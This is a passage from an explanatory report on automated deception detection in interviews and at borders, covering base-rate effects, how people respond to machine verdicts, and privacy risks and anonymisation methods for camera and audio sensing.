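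The source of the final test clips is also unclear. They can't be just the 382 clips from the first stage, because no whole number of correct answers out of 382 gives the winner's score of 71.35%. The more common class must have made up at least 55.8% of the final clips, because the second-placed system's correct answers in one class alone made up that share. The second- and third-placed systems therefore beat always guessing the more common class by less than two percentage points, if at all.

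The winner probably did much better than a constant guess, which could have matched its score of 71.4% only if one class made up more than 71% of the clips. The second and third systems would then have had to predict the rarer class fairly often and be wrong nearly every time, which is unlikely. If the more common class made up 57% of the clips, the winner beat a constant guess by about 14 points.

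The winning team first used software to measure action units and emotions. Fixed rules then turned the measurements for each stretch of video into phrases, such as "clearly active" for an unusually strong movement. A language model used these phrases to write a paragraph about the person's behaviour and to produce three numbers, for mental effort, conflicting emotions and suppressed emotion. The team combined this analysis with the other evidence in a four-stream network.

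This design may carry over better because a raised lip corner is the same movement in a courtroom and a television studio, whereas raw images and sound also contain the lighting and background noise. The 2025 runner-up's analysis gives this idea some support, since measurements of facial behaviour overlapped across datasets much more than audio did, although the averages of the facial measurements still differed. But the winner's score is for the complete system, so measuring how much the written descriptions contributed would require testing it again without them.

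The winning system's accuracy rose by nine points between the two competitions, but this is a poor measure of progress because the training data changed and the final test clips may have been easier. Testing both winning systems on the same new recordings would be a fairer comparison.

### A convincing test for real interviews

The 2026 winner would be a good system to test on real interviews. Its developers would first freeze the system, then record candidates at several employers not involved in its development. People who had not seen its scores would then label the checkable answers, separating lies from mistakes as described earlier.

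Because most answers would probably be true, AUC would be a better main measure than accuracy, reported with the false-alarm rate at a threshold chosen in advance. The system should have a clearly higher AUC than one that uses only the words, and it should do so at every employer, since an average could hide a failure at one of them.

If the system wrongly flagged 3% of the honest candidates in a group, the test would need about 280 honest candidates from that group to show with reasonable confidence that the true rate was below 5%. It could need about 1,300 people to detect a gain of three percentage points in accuracy over the best single channel, as in the earlier example. A good result in a test of this size would show that the system can detect lies about checkable facts in interviews like these. The developer would need another test before using the system to detect lies about a candidate's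 motives, or before using it in police questioning.

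## Using a score in a real interview

A system that passes a test like this will still be wrong about some people. The share of people it flags as deceptive who are actually honest depends on how many interviewees lie. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 interviewees lie, and that the system is right about 70% of the liars and 70% of the honest people. It flags 35 liars and 285 of the 950 honest people, so only 35 of the 320 flags, or 11%, are correct.

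Most flags are wrong because honest people outnumber liars by 19 to 1. A flag still carries some information, which a simple formula describes:

odds of lying after a flag = odds before × (share of liars flagged ÷ share of honest people flagged)

Here the odds that the interviewee is lying rise from 1:19 to about 1:8. The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of interviewees who lie.

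| Share of interviewees who lie | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 50% | 70% |

Many deception datasets contain roughly equal numbers of lies and truths, as in the last row. If a system trained on such a dataset gives a candidate a score of 0.70, a recruiter may think there is a 70% chance that she is lying. If only 5% of candidates lie, the same evidence puts the chance at 11%. A vendor could correct the scores, but only with a good estimate of how many candidates lie, which employers rarely have.

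### Twenty answers in one interview

The problem gets worse when a system scores every answer separately. Suppose an honest candidate gives 20 answers, each with an independent 30% chance of a flag. Her chance of getting no flags is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. Of the 950 honest people, probably all but one would get at least one flag.

Counting the flags doesn't help much. Over 20 answers, an honest candidate would average 6 flags, and a candidate who lied in one answer would average 6.4.

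Real errors are correlated, because the system may repeatedly flag a candidate with a stiff face or a stammer and never flag others. In the extreme case, it would flag the same 30% of honest people on every answer and never flag the rest. Fewer honest people would be accused than if errors were independent, but those accused would seem to lie on every answer. If errors were independent, an employer who wanted to flag no more than 5% of honest people at least once over 20 answers would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per answer.

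### Setting the threshold

An employer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. The table shows the system from the first example at three thresholds, assuming that the scores of liars and honest people are normally distributed with equal spread.

| Honest people flagged | Liars flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 285 of 950 (30%) | 35 of 50 | 11% |
| 48 of 950 (5%) | 14 of 50 | 23% |
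| 10 of 950 (1%) | 5 of 50 | About a third |

The strictest threshold flags only a small share of the honest people, but it misses 45 of the 50 liars, and most of the people it flags are still honest.

If a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed lie, the employer should act only when the chance of lying is above 80%. If that chance starts at 5%, raising it to 80% takes evidence that is 76 times as common among liars as among honest people. A flag at the strictest threshold in the table is only about ten times as common among liars. A clinic screening for depression might sensibly choose a much lower threshold, since a false alarm there may lead only to a second appointment.

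Developers often choose a threshold that suits their test data. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) studied how people use machine verdicts. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of true and false statements about weekend plans, and it classified about 67% of them correctly. It caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements. If only 5% of statements were lies, about 8% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

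### Withholding a verdict

A system can also give no verdict when its score is near the middle. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) tested a version of this on the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants talk briefly, and then each secretly chooses to split the prize or steal it. Nearly all promise to split, but 46% steal.

A model that used facial, vocal and verbal measurements predicted 65.6% of the choices correctly on new videos, compared with 53.5% for people. The contestant's age and the size of the prize were also important to its predictions. An employer would struggle to defend treating younger candidates as less honest, so part of the model's advantage would be unusable in hiring.

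The researchers then looked only at videos where the model put the chance of one outcome above 70%. In those videos, its predictions that a contestant would split were more reliable (79.3% correct) than its predictions that a contestant would steal (64.3% correct).

Someone still has to judge the answers without a verdict, and the recruiter may treat a missing verdict as suspicious. In one condition of the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, judges could ask for the classifier's verdict but never received it. Those who asked made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the judges knew only that the verdict was unavailable. Employers also need to check who gets no verdict, because poor lighting or unclear speech could make missing verdicts more common for some groups.

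### Comparing a candidate with herself

Comparing each answer with the same person's earlier answers can also reduce errors, because it removes constant differences between people, such as a naturally high voice.

The comparison has a cost, because the earlier answers vary for reasons of their own. Suppose the recruiter uses the average of n earlier answers as a baseline, and r is the correlation between two ordinary answers by the same person. If a lie adds the same amount to everyone's measurement, the comparison separates lies from truths better than the raw measurement only if:

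r > 1 ÷ (n + 1)

The correlation has to be above 0.5 with one earlier answer, but only above 0.2 with four. Pitch probably meets this threshold easily, since a person's voice stays much the same through an interview, but a brief frown may not.

The MuDD experiment gives some support to comparing a person's answers with each other, since its systems did better when they could compare all of a student's denials. But those denials were nearly identical. In a job interview, small talk is a poor baseline for a question about a dismissal, because that question makes honest candidates nervous too. A fairer baseline would be an equally uncomfortable question whose answer the recruiter has already checked.

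### How people respond to a machine's verdict

Leaving the final decision to a person may not make the system's errors matter less, though many vendors would say it does. The review of lie detection from text by Loconte and colleagues cites studies in which people made an accurate system less accurate, and evidence that people sometimes rely on a system too much.

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 true and false statements about people's plans for the next week. Their software classified 69% of the test statements correctly. Judges then read the statements with a slider already set to the software's estimate. Accuracy fell to chance when they could move the slider anywhere, and was no better than the software's when they could move it only 10 points on a 100-point scale. The judges probably overrode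 correct classifications of lies because people tend to assume that others are honest.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 373 people saw the verdicts of an invented system. Half saw a system that was right 89% of the time, and the rest saw one that was right 54% of the time. The better system had an AUC of 0.90 by itself, but the people who used it reached only 0.76. On a 100-point scale, they moved its accusations an average of 17 points towards "truthful", but moved its "truthful" verdicts only 3 points the other way.

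People also departed further from the system's more confident accusations. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who ignores the system and believes the speaker ends up further from a confident accusation than from a less confident one. But the scale doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. With the poor system, people reached an AUC of 0.57, not significantly better than the system's 0.54.

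Machine verdicts can also make people more likely to accuse others of lying. Von Schenk and colleagues asked each of 2,040 judges to decide whether one statement was a lie. Judges earned a bonus for being right, and the statement's writer could lose money if accused.

| Condition | Judges who accused | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| No machine verdict | 19% | 46% |
| Everyone shown the verdict | 30% | 56% |
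| Verdict available for 5 pence | 32% | 51% |

Only about a third of judges bought the software's verdict. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of the buyers accused the person of lying, compared with 40% of the judges who were shown the same verdict without asking for it. Buyers may have trusted the software more to begin with, since judges who thought it better than humans were more likely to want its verdict. A recruiter whose employer has paid for a lie detector may behave more like a buyer.

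The judges knew that half the statements were lies, so they were too trusting when they made accusations only 19% of the time. The extra accusations brought them closer to the truth. In an interview where 5% of people lie, the same change would mostly harm honest people.

When people see the score matters too. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed participants 20 *Golden Balls* videos and flagged a player as very likely to steal in two of them and very likely to split in two others. Three of the four flags were correct. For the videos flagged for stealing, participants were right 60.9% of the time if they saw the flag before watching, 46.9% if they saw it afterwards, and 40.7% if they saw no flag. Many of those who saw the flag afterwards said they had relied on their own opinion.

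Early flags helped because they were good. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) found that bad advice does harm, using transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, the game show described earlier. Participants guessed which of the three contestants was honest, then saw GPT-4's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose transcripts so that GPT-4's guesses were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time.

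Participants who didn't know how good the model's advice was switched their answers about equally often in all three groups, in 22% to 25% of cases. They expected the model to be right about 60% of the time. Those advised by the worst model ended up less accurate than they had been alone. Telling them its true accuracy cut switching from 22% to 14% and prevented the drop in accuracy.

These experiments used volunteers who had little at stake, and all but one used only text, so they can't show exactly what a recruiter would do. They do suggest that having a person review the score is not a reliable safeguard. An employer could ask recruiters to record their own judgement before they see a score, which would protect candidates from a weak system but lose the benefit of a good one. The recruiter also needs to know what share of flags are correct among real candidates, because a system can be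 70% accurate even when only 11% of its flags are correct.

### Trials at the border

The best-known field project is iBorderCtrl, which the European Union funded with €4.5 million. Travellers would sit at a webcam at home and answer questions from a virtual border guard. Software would analyse their faces for signs of lying, and a risk score would help a human guard decide how closely to check them. The plan was for about a dozen questions, according to *EU project iBorderCtrl is the lie detector coming or not* (2021), so repeated false alarms were a danger.

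Before the trials, Biometric Update's *EU to pilot AI facial analysis to catch dishonest travelers* reported that an earlier version of the lie detector had a 76% success rate in early testing. If that rate applied equally to liars and honest people, and 1 traveller in 100 lied, about 3% of the travellers it flagged would be lying.

The official summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, describes "extensive piloting tests" in three countries with Hungarian, Latvian and Greek border officers. It calls some components' results promising but gives no error rate. But in an answer to the European Parliament, *Parliamentary question*, EU commissioner Johansson (2020) said that the trials involved only project staff and that the project had never planned to pilot a working system.

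The two accounts may partly agree, because the border agencies were project partners and their officers could count as staff. But a reporter for The Intercept (2019) also took the test, and got the result only by filing a data access request. If most participants were staff acting as travellers, the trials could show whether the equipment worked and whether officers could use it, but not how often it would wrongly flag a real traveller as lying.

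Apparently nobody evaluated how many people the project's system classed as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it made more errors for some groups. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the commissioner had to admit this. Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, was suing for the project's documents and strongly opposes the technology, so this is one side's account, though it is consistent with the lack of figures in the official summary.

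Courts let the public see iBorderCtrl's general discussion of lie-detection technology but allowed the EU to withhold information on the system's own reliability and discrimination risks, to protect commercial interests. On its website, the project acknowledged that false alarms might prejudice a border guard against a traveller, in a passage that Techdirt quotes. It also said there were no plans to introduce the system. Officers did not use the system to refuse anyone entry during the pilot, according to Biometric Update's *Show documents on public funding for biometric lie detector system*.

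Frontex, the EU border agency, began funding related research at the University of Arizona in 2009. The university developed AVATAR, a kiosk where an on-screen agent interviews travellers and sensors record their responses. That research used simulated interrogations. As in laboratory studies of lying, honest people have much less to fear in a simulation than at a real border.

### Facial analysis in hiring

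Employers have used automated video interviews on a much larger scale, usually to predict job performance rather than to detect lies. HireVue, an American company that sells such interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis in its assessments. It said language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value, and it continued to score what candidates said.

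This agrees with the tests described earlier, in which video usually added little to the words. But HireVue relied on internal research, so outsiders can't tell how much the face contributed to earlier candidates' scores, or whether it caused errors that the words alone would have avoided. The withdrawal also doesn't show that the remaining scores are accurate. To check that, an employer would need to compare them with how the people it hired later performed, and it would still know little about those it rejected.

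### Interviewees who know about the software

Liars may change their behaviour once they know that software will assess them. Kleinberg and Verschuere told all the writers in their experiment that human experts would read their statements and an automated system would assess them. The software still reached 69% accuracy, so the warning did not make detection impossible. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so it can't show how much difference the warning made.

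The writers in that study also had only one attempt and didn't know what the software measured. A job candidate could practise with similar software to see which answers raise the score, then add details or pause longer if that helps. If many candidates did this, a system's accuracy could fall after its first months of use even though the software hadn't changed.

Honest people may adapt too. A candidate who has heard that pauses look suspicious may rush her answers and leave out details that would have supported them. Breyer predicts that such systems will gradually produce passive people who try not to attract attention. None of these experiments measured this effect.

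### Asking better questions

An interviewer can also make lies easier to detect by changing the questions, most simply by asking for details that someone could check. A candidate who truthfully says her project ended can name the manager who closed it and the month it happened. A liar has to leave out such details or risk being caught giving false ones.

Strategic use of evidence means asking about a fact before revealing what one knows about it. For example, a recruiter may have a reference that mentions a complaint against the candidate. He first asks how the job ended, then whether anyone had raised concerns about her work, and then shows her the reference. If she denied any complaint, she now has to explain the contradiction. The recruiter still has to listen to her explanation, because the reference may be wrong or the complaint may have been baseless.

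A third method makes lying mentally harder, for example by asking for events in reverse order. Loconte and colleagues report 71% accuracy for this method, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Checkable details alone gave about 60%, while Loconte, Monaro and colleagues put evidence-based methods in general, including strategic use of evidence, at around 70%. These gains may be overstated, because many of the studies were small and tested a scoring rule on the same statements used to develop it. Scoring answers by hand also takes time and training.

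Good questions alone do not make people good at detecting lies. In a study of interviews with unexpected questions, cited by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, untrained judges who read the transcripts were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. Software was right 69.4% to 77.3% of the time on the same task. Better questions and automated analysis may therefore work best together, although this was only one study.

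A score that is 71% accurate has the same base-rate problem as any other. If 5% of candidates lied, only about 11% of its suspicions would be correct. Recruiters can check some answers, however, such as whether a candidate has a degree. If all 50 liars in the first example had invented a degree, checking the 320 flagged candidates with their universities would expose 35 of the liars, while checking 320 at random would expose about 16. Even a weak score could therefore save some work. But checking all 1,000 candidates would expose nearly all 50 liars without relying on a score from a face or a voice.

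## Whether contactless sensing is more private, and how to make it so

An employer has to record a candidate before it can score her, and proponents of cameras argue that filming her intrudes less on her privacy than a worn sensor would. They usually reason that a camera doesn't touch her body, that it records only what someone in the room could perceive, and that nobody can reasonably call that private.

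### The case for cameras

The argument for contactless sensing is most convincing when the alternative is a polygraph. The candidate has to let a stranger fit electrodes to her fingers, she feels them throughout the interview, and the examiner has to leave long pauses for her skin to recover. Someone who can forget about the equipment will probably talk more naturally.

A camera system can also hold less medical information. If it keeps only a transcript of the candidate's words and a count of her smiles, the company has no record of her sweating or heartbeat to lose, sell or pass to an insurer. An online interview already uses a camera, so the analysis needs no new device.

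These are real advantages, but a candidate relaxes partly because nothing reminds her that software is measuring her. The video itself may also contain medical information, so a company avoids holding any only if it deletes the video.

### Signals that nobody in the room can see

A camera can record a candidate's pulse, which a recruiter across the table can't see. Zhou, Paruchuri and colleagues (2025) write in *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations* that the pulse typically changes a pixel's intensity by less than 1%. They warn that others could use this signal without consent to infer illness, stress or emotion. *Balancing cardiac privacy with quality in video recordings* lists breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure among the quantities, besides heart rate, that researchers have estimated with ordinary colour cameras.

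A camera can therefore capture more than an onlooker could perceive. Zhu and colleagues' competition covered both lies and heart rate, and they chose these signals partly because people can hardly see them.

The tests described earlier found that heart rates measured from video are sometimes badly wrong when people talk or the light changes. These errors limit what an employer can learn about a candidate's health, but they can still harm her if the employer believes the reading. If a passing cloud makes the software report 110 beats per minute, she may seem ill or frightened when she is neither.

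### What happens to the recording

Some private facts are visible to anyone. A tremor may suggest Parkinson's disease, for example, and a candidate may accept that the recruiter notices it but not want a software company to store it. *Balancing cardiac privacy with quality in video recordings* cites a definition of health privacy as a person's right to control who collects, uses and discloses their health information. By that definition, being able to see the tremor doesn't entitle someone to record it.

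A recording also lasts longer than a recruiter's memory of a frown. A company with the video can replay the frown in slow motion, compare it with thousands of others, and analyse it again with software that didn't exist on the day of the interview.

Research on deception already depends on this kind of reuse. The witnesses in Real-life Trial were speaking to a court, and researchers later used their testimony to train lie detectors. The DOLOS clips came from a comedy show on YouTube. Everyone in them is a public figure, as Zhu and colleagues point out, whereas job candidates generally aren't.

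Even research intended to protect privacy reuses people's pictures. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) merged four collections of pictures to compare methods of disguising faces. The collections, which other researchers had built to train face recognition, held about 70 million pictures of some 3 million people. The team sharpened many of the blurry ones and kept 99,928 pictures in total for its tests. A low-resolution picture that seems harmless today may reveal more after such sharpening.

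Cameras can work without anyone noticing. *Preserving privacy and video quality through remote physiological signal removal* (Bhutani, Elgendi and Menon, 2025) warns about devices that collect health data secretly. A candidate on a video call sees the same screen whether or not software is analysing her. The call may also pick up people who aren't candidates, such as a flatmate walking through the picture or a child talking in the next room.

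Face and voice also reveal who someone is. The employer already knows the candidate's name, so this matters mainly if the recording reaches a vendor, a researcher or a thief. In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how well software matches voices. They reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the software is set to miss true matches at the same rate as it accepts false ones. It ranges from 0% for perfect identification to 50% for guessing. The rate was 0.4% for people reading audiobooks and 3.0% to 6.5% for people in conversation.

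Suppose a thief has a recording of one candidate's voice and a second set of recordings that includes her and 1,000 other people. Voice-matching software with an equal error rate of 3% would have a 97% chance of matching her two recordings, and would wrongly match about 30 of the other people. The matches alone may not prove who she is, but a job title or an accent could easily narrow the list to one person.

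### What a wristband reveals

A wristband doesn't record the candidate's face or voice, or anyone she lives with, but its pulse and skin conductance readings are health information from the start, whereas someone has to extract a pulse from a video. If she wears it all day rather than only for the interview, the data may also show when she exercised, rested or fell ill. The readings may pass through the manufacturer's app and servers before they reach the employer, which gives the manufacturer access to them. If they are stored under her name, leaving out her face does little to protect her privacy.

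The main privacy advantage of a contact sensor is that interviewees can see it and take it off, so they know when the measurement starts and can end it without relying on anyone's promise. People who wear a watch all day may forget that it is measuring them, but a finger clip fitted for a half-hour interview is hard to overlook.

According to *Balancing cardiac privacy with quality in video recordings*, nearly 75% of surveyed patients in the United States worried about keeping their health information secure. Most were very or extremely worried that someone would use it to deny them insurance, healthcare or a job. An employer who records a pulse, with or without contact, is collecting the kind of information these patients feared would be used against them.

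These surveys covered health information in general and didn't compare a camera with a wristband. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to tell people what each device can measure before asking them to choose. Someone who thinks a webcam records only her appearance might prefer it to a wristband until she learns that it can also record her pulse. Researchers should also ask people who have just been through a real interview, because volunteers have less reason to worry about how an employer will use the data.

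### A claim of anonymity

Developers who want to keep the benefits of a camera often replace the recording with measurements taken from it. The organisers of the two deception competitions described earlier gave teams facial measurements from OpenFace, emotion estimates and mel spectrograms of the sound instead of recordings. Lin and colleagues wrote that the 2025 features contain no identifiable information, and Zhu and colleagues called the 2026 features anonymised.

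A mel spectrogram shows how strong the sound is in each of several dozen frequency bands, many times a second. It leaves out the phase, which describes how the sound waves line up in time, but software can estimate the phase well enough to produce intelligible speech.

In *From Sound to Occupancy*, Chae and Son (2026) designed a sensor that listens for signs that someone is in a room, and tested what an attacker could learn from the data it transmits. They reconstructed speech from spectrograms with 64 bands and 100 slices a second. A speech recogniser recovered 94.3% of the words from the reconstructed speech, compared with 94.5% from the original recordings. A neural network trained on labelled speech from 40 people identified the speaker in 98.2% of new recordings.

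The recordings were clean readings of books, and the attacker had samples of every possible speaker, so a noisy interview would be harder to attack. But Franzreb and colleagues also matched voices from mel spectrograms, and their method remained accurate on spontaneous conversation. A detailed spectrogram is closer to a recording of speech than to an anonymous measurement.

How much a spectrogram reveals depends on its level of detail, which Lin and colleagues do not give for the competition's spectrograms. If each clip became a small image with few time slices per second, most of the words might be lost. The speaker might still be identifiable, because a person's usual pitch and tone change much more slowly than the sounds that make up words.

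The facial measurements are less revealing, but they aren't clearly anonymous. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) describes using an earlier version of OpenFace to measure action units, head position and gaze, then combining them with hand gestures to model one person's mannerisms. The approach builds on people's distinctive habits of movement. Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns.

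People can be recognised from their facial movements even when their appearance is removed. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) cites experiments in which viewers did this with identical animated heads, and two systems that identified people well from an avatar's movement alone. *Unveil the Mask* (2026) lists action-unit statistics among the measurements that carry personal cues. Identifying a person this way requires other videos of them, which are easy to find for a celebrity and often available for a job candidate.

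File names can also identify people. Lin and colleagues' instructions for submitting results include a sample entry called "SJ_BOL_EP3_lie_4", which appears to combine someone's initials with the name of a dataset, an episode number and the correct answer. If the real files had names like this, anyone could find the clip by watching the episode, without analysing any features.

Identification would do little extra harm to the television guests, whose clips are already public. It could harm the volunteers in MU3D more, because they described people they actually liked or disliked. Even if nobody recognises a volunteer's voice, the recovered words might name the person described, which would be awkward.

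### Sending measurements instead of video

An interview system can take its measurements on the candidate's own computer and send the employer only those measurements. This keeps the picture of her living room off the employer's server and prevents many later uses of the recording.

For acted emotion, replacing pictures with facial measurements may reduce accuracy only a little. *A Privacy-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Facial Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes systems that reduced each picture of an actor to 478 points on the face and 52 numbers describing facial movements, then discarded the picture. On actors who were not in the training data, the best of these systems correctly identified which of six emotions the actor was showing 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for a network that received the pictures.

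This result shows that the points retain a good deal of information about acted expressions, but not that points work better than pictures. The researchers had trained only the last layers of the picture network, and its earlier layers had learned from general photographs instead of faces. They also varied the training examples for the point-based systems but not for the picture network. A stronger video system might well beat both.

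The facial points also retain information about the actor. The software centres them on the nose and divides their coordinates by the distance from forehead to chin, which removes the effect of sitting closer to the camera but leaves the proportions of the face. *Towards Emotion Recognition with 3D Pointclouds Obtained from Facial Expression Images* (2026) warns that facial points extracted on a device still allow others to identify the person. The developer could send only the 52 movement values, but these may reveal someone's habits of expression.

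Chae and Son measured how well different kinds of audio measurement protect privacy. They trained some networks to detect human sounds while making it hard for a second network to identify the speaker. They also tried subtracting the background noise and sending fewer numbers.

| Data sent by the device | Words recovered | Speaker identified | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, 100 slices a second | 94.3% | 98.2% | 94.3% |
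| Average and spread of each band, once a second | 0.8% | 97.8% | 88.6% |
| 32 learned numbers a second | 0.9% | 76.8% | 81.9% |
| 32 numbers, noise subtracted, trained to hide the speaker | 0.5% | 55.3% | 60.1% |
| 8 numbers, noise subtracted | 0.1% | 46.6% | 66.7% |
| 8 numbers, noise subtracted, trained to hide the speaker | 0.2% | 33.6% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | – | 2.5% | 53.0% |

Averaging over a second removed almost all the words but hardly affected how well speakers could be identified. An interview system that sends only average pitch and loudness may therefore keep the candidate's answers private without hiding who gave them. Training a network to hide the speaker's identity can expose other traits. With eight numbers, it lowered identification from 46.6% to 33.6% but made the speaker's sex much easier to detect.

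On recordings from real offices, Chae and Son's 32-number network detected human sounds just as well after they trained it to hide the speaker's identity, but with eight numbers, the same training lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.74. Hiding the speaker would probably be harder when detecting emotion than when detecting typing, because pitch and loudness carry both emotion and identity. *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022) reports that pitch alone identified the speaker among 921 people 37% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

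Reducing the precision of the sensor's output is a simple alternative. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) studied cameras mounted close to the eye, like those in a headset. Using the estimated direction of gaze, they matched 72.6% of samples to the correct person among 36 known people. Rounding the direction to the nearest cell of a grid reduced this to 38.1%, while the average gaze error rose only from 7.14 to 7.43 degrees.

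Using coarser data reduced accuracy so little here because the original estimates were already off by about seven degrees. A more accurate eye tracker would lose more accuracy, but an interviewer who only wants to know whether the candidate looked away from the screen doesn't need the extra precision.

All of each person's data came from one recording session, so these identification rates don't prove that people can be identified by their gaze over time. Software identified people 95.5% of the time from just six numbers describing the position and brightness of the eye image, so it may have recognised how the headset sat on someone's face that day. Even that would let an attacker link two supposedly anonymous answers from the same interview.

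The study also gives a good reason not to judge a camera's privacy by how its pictures look. Vimalkanth and Mitra simulated a camera without a lens, whose pictures look like meaningless patterns. Software identified people from these pictures 96.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% from ordinary pictures of the eye.

### Deleting the recording

Processing on the device protects the candidate only if the software discards the recording. She usually has to trust the employer on this, since the employer chose the software. Chae and Son exclude attacks on the device itself from their tests, because anyone who controls the device can hear the original sound.

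Deleting the video can also hurt the candidate. If the system mistakes a shadow for a frown, she can't prove the error once the video is gone. Nor can the recruiter check the reasons a language model gives for its assessment, and in the tests described earlier, such models sometimes reported behaviour that hadn't occurred. A reasonable compromise is to give the candidate the only full copy. She could then use it to challenge a score, but the employer couldn't analyse it again.

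The measurements left after deletion need protection too, particularly if a network learned from data what to measure. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) reports that researchers rebuilt patients' faces from a network's internal descriptions of them. One reconstruction looked very like the patient, and another was a poor likeness but still showed unusual features that could have identified the person. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) found that faces can also be rebuilt from the descriptions used for face recognition, including some from systems designed to protect privacy. Developers who store measurements should prefer a short list of action units, which contains much less detail than these descriptions.

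### Replacing the face but keeping the expression

If people need to see the interview, software can disguise the candidate instead of removing the picture. Blurring her face is easy, but it hides her expressions from the recruiter. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (Celona, Bianco and Schettini, 2026) also cites evidence that blurring doesn't reliably defeat modern face recognition.

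One method removes the head from a picture and uses a neural network to generate a new one. The network must fit the new face to 68 points on the original, so the eyebrows and mouth keep their shape. The earlier version it builds on used only seven points, on the ears, eyes, nose and shoulders, and missed most of the expression. After generating the face, the method copies the original's lighting and average skin colour onto it.

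Copying the skin colour could be a problem in video, because software that matched the colour of every frame might carry the real pulse over to the invented face. Celona and colleagues worked with still pictures, where this doesn't arise, so a developer who wanted to use the method for interviews would have to check whether it happens in video.

Wei and colleagues compared 12 ways of disguising a face. Some add a faint pattern that disrupts face-recognition software, while others alter or replace the face. The researchers ran the same measuring software on the original and disguised faces and scored how closely the readings agreed, with 1 meaning identical. The table shows six of the methods. A face counts as hidden if recognition software, set so that it wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of strangers, no longer matches the disguised face to the original.

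| Method | Faces hidden | Expression | Micro-expression | Gaze | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM (added pattern) | 93–96% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| TI-DIM (added pattern) | 93–96% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| CIAGAN (new face) | 93–96% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon (added pattern) | At most 27% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| WeakenDiff (altered face) | Under 1% | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
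| Adv-Makeup (make-up around the eyes) | None | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Only the first three methods hid most faces, and all of them damaged the measurements. Wei and colleagues checked the expression scores against pictures labelled by people, and found that each score was within 0.06 of the fraction of its accuracy that the software kept on altered faces. An emotion system that was right 60% of the time on original faces would therefore be right about 47% of the time with TIP-IM and 32% with CIAGAN.

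TIP-IM looks like the best compromise, but it hides the candidate only from software. Its pattern leaves her face visible, so a colleague who watched the video would recognise her. CIAGAN gives her a different face but loses nearly half the expression. None of the 12 methods hid a person's identity behind a convincing new face while keeping most of the expression.

The protection from added patterns may not last either. Celona and colleagues note that a pattern designed to fool one recognition system often fails against others. Most of the methods that Wei and colleagues tested failed against three modern systems, although their developers had presented them as protecting privacy. The disguises did seem to work about equally well across groups, since the overall scores differed little between women and men or between seven ethnic groups.

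### Hiding the pulse

WeakenDiff destroyed most of the heart-rate signal while hiding almost no faces, and Adv-Makeup left both the pulse and the identity intact. Developers therefore can't rely on a face disguise to protect a candidate's health information and have to treat the pulse separately.

Bhutani and colleagues tested eleven simple methods, including blurring, adding random noise and averaging pictures over time. Averaging each picture with those from the second before it largely cancels out the rise and fall in colour at each heartbeat. It would also fade a frown lasting a fifth of a second, so the method is poorly suited to a system that looks for brief expressions.

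Zhou and colleagues overwrite the pulse instead. Their software takes a video and a requested heart rate, such as 80 bpm, and changes the colours of the face to match that rate. On three collections of edited videos, pulse-reading software gave results that differed from the requested rate by 10 to 11 bpm on average. In one test with a target of 120 bpm, the edits misled all seven pulse-reading methods they tried. The edited videos scored 0.94 to 0.98 for visual similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical.

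The editing software shrinks the face to 72 by 72 pixels and slightly distorts edges and fine texture. Similarity scores don't show whether expression software can still measure a raised lip corner in the edited face, so a developer would need to run the expression software before and after editing. *rePPG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that inserts a chosen pulse while keeping the person's appearance.

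A candidate who expected an employer to measure her pulse could also use tools like these to fake a steady 65 bpm in a video she sends. This is another reason for employers not to rely on heart rates from video they didn't record themselves.

### Disguising the voice but keeping the emotion

Voice disguises usually separate the speaker's words, prosody and identity, then generate new speech with a different identity. *Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes the aim as hiding the speaker while keeping the speech clear, natural and emotionally accurate. These aims conflict because pitch conveys emotion but also follows patterns characteristic of the speaker.

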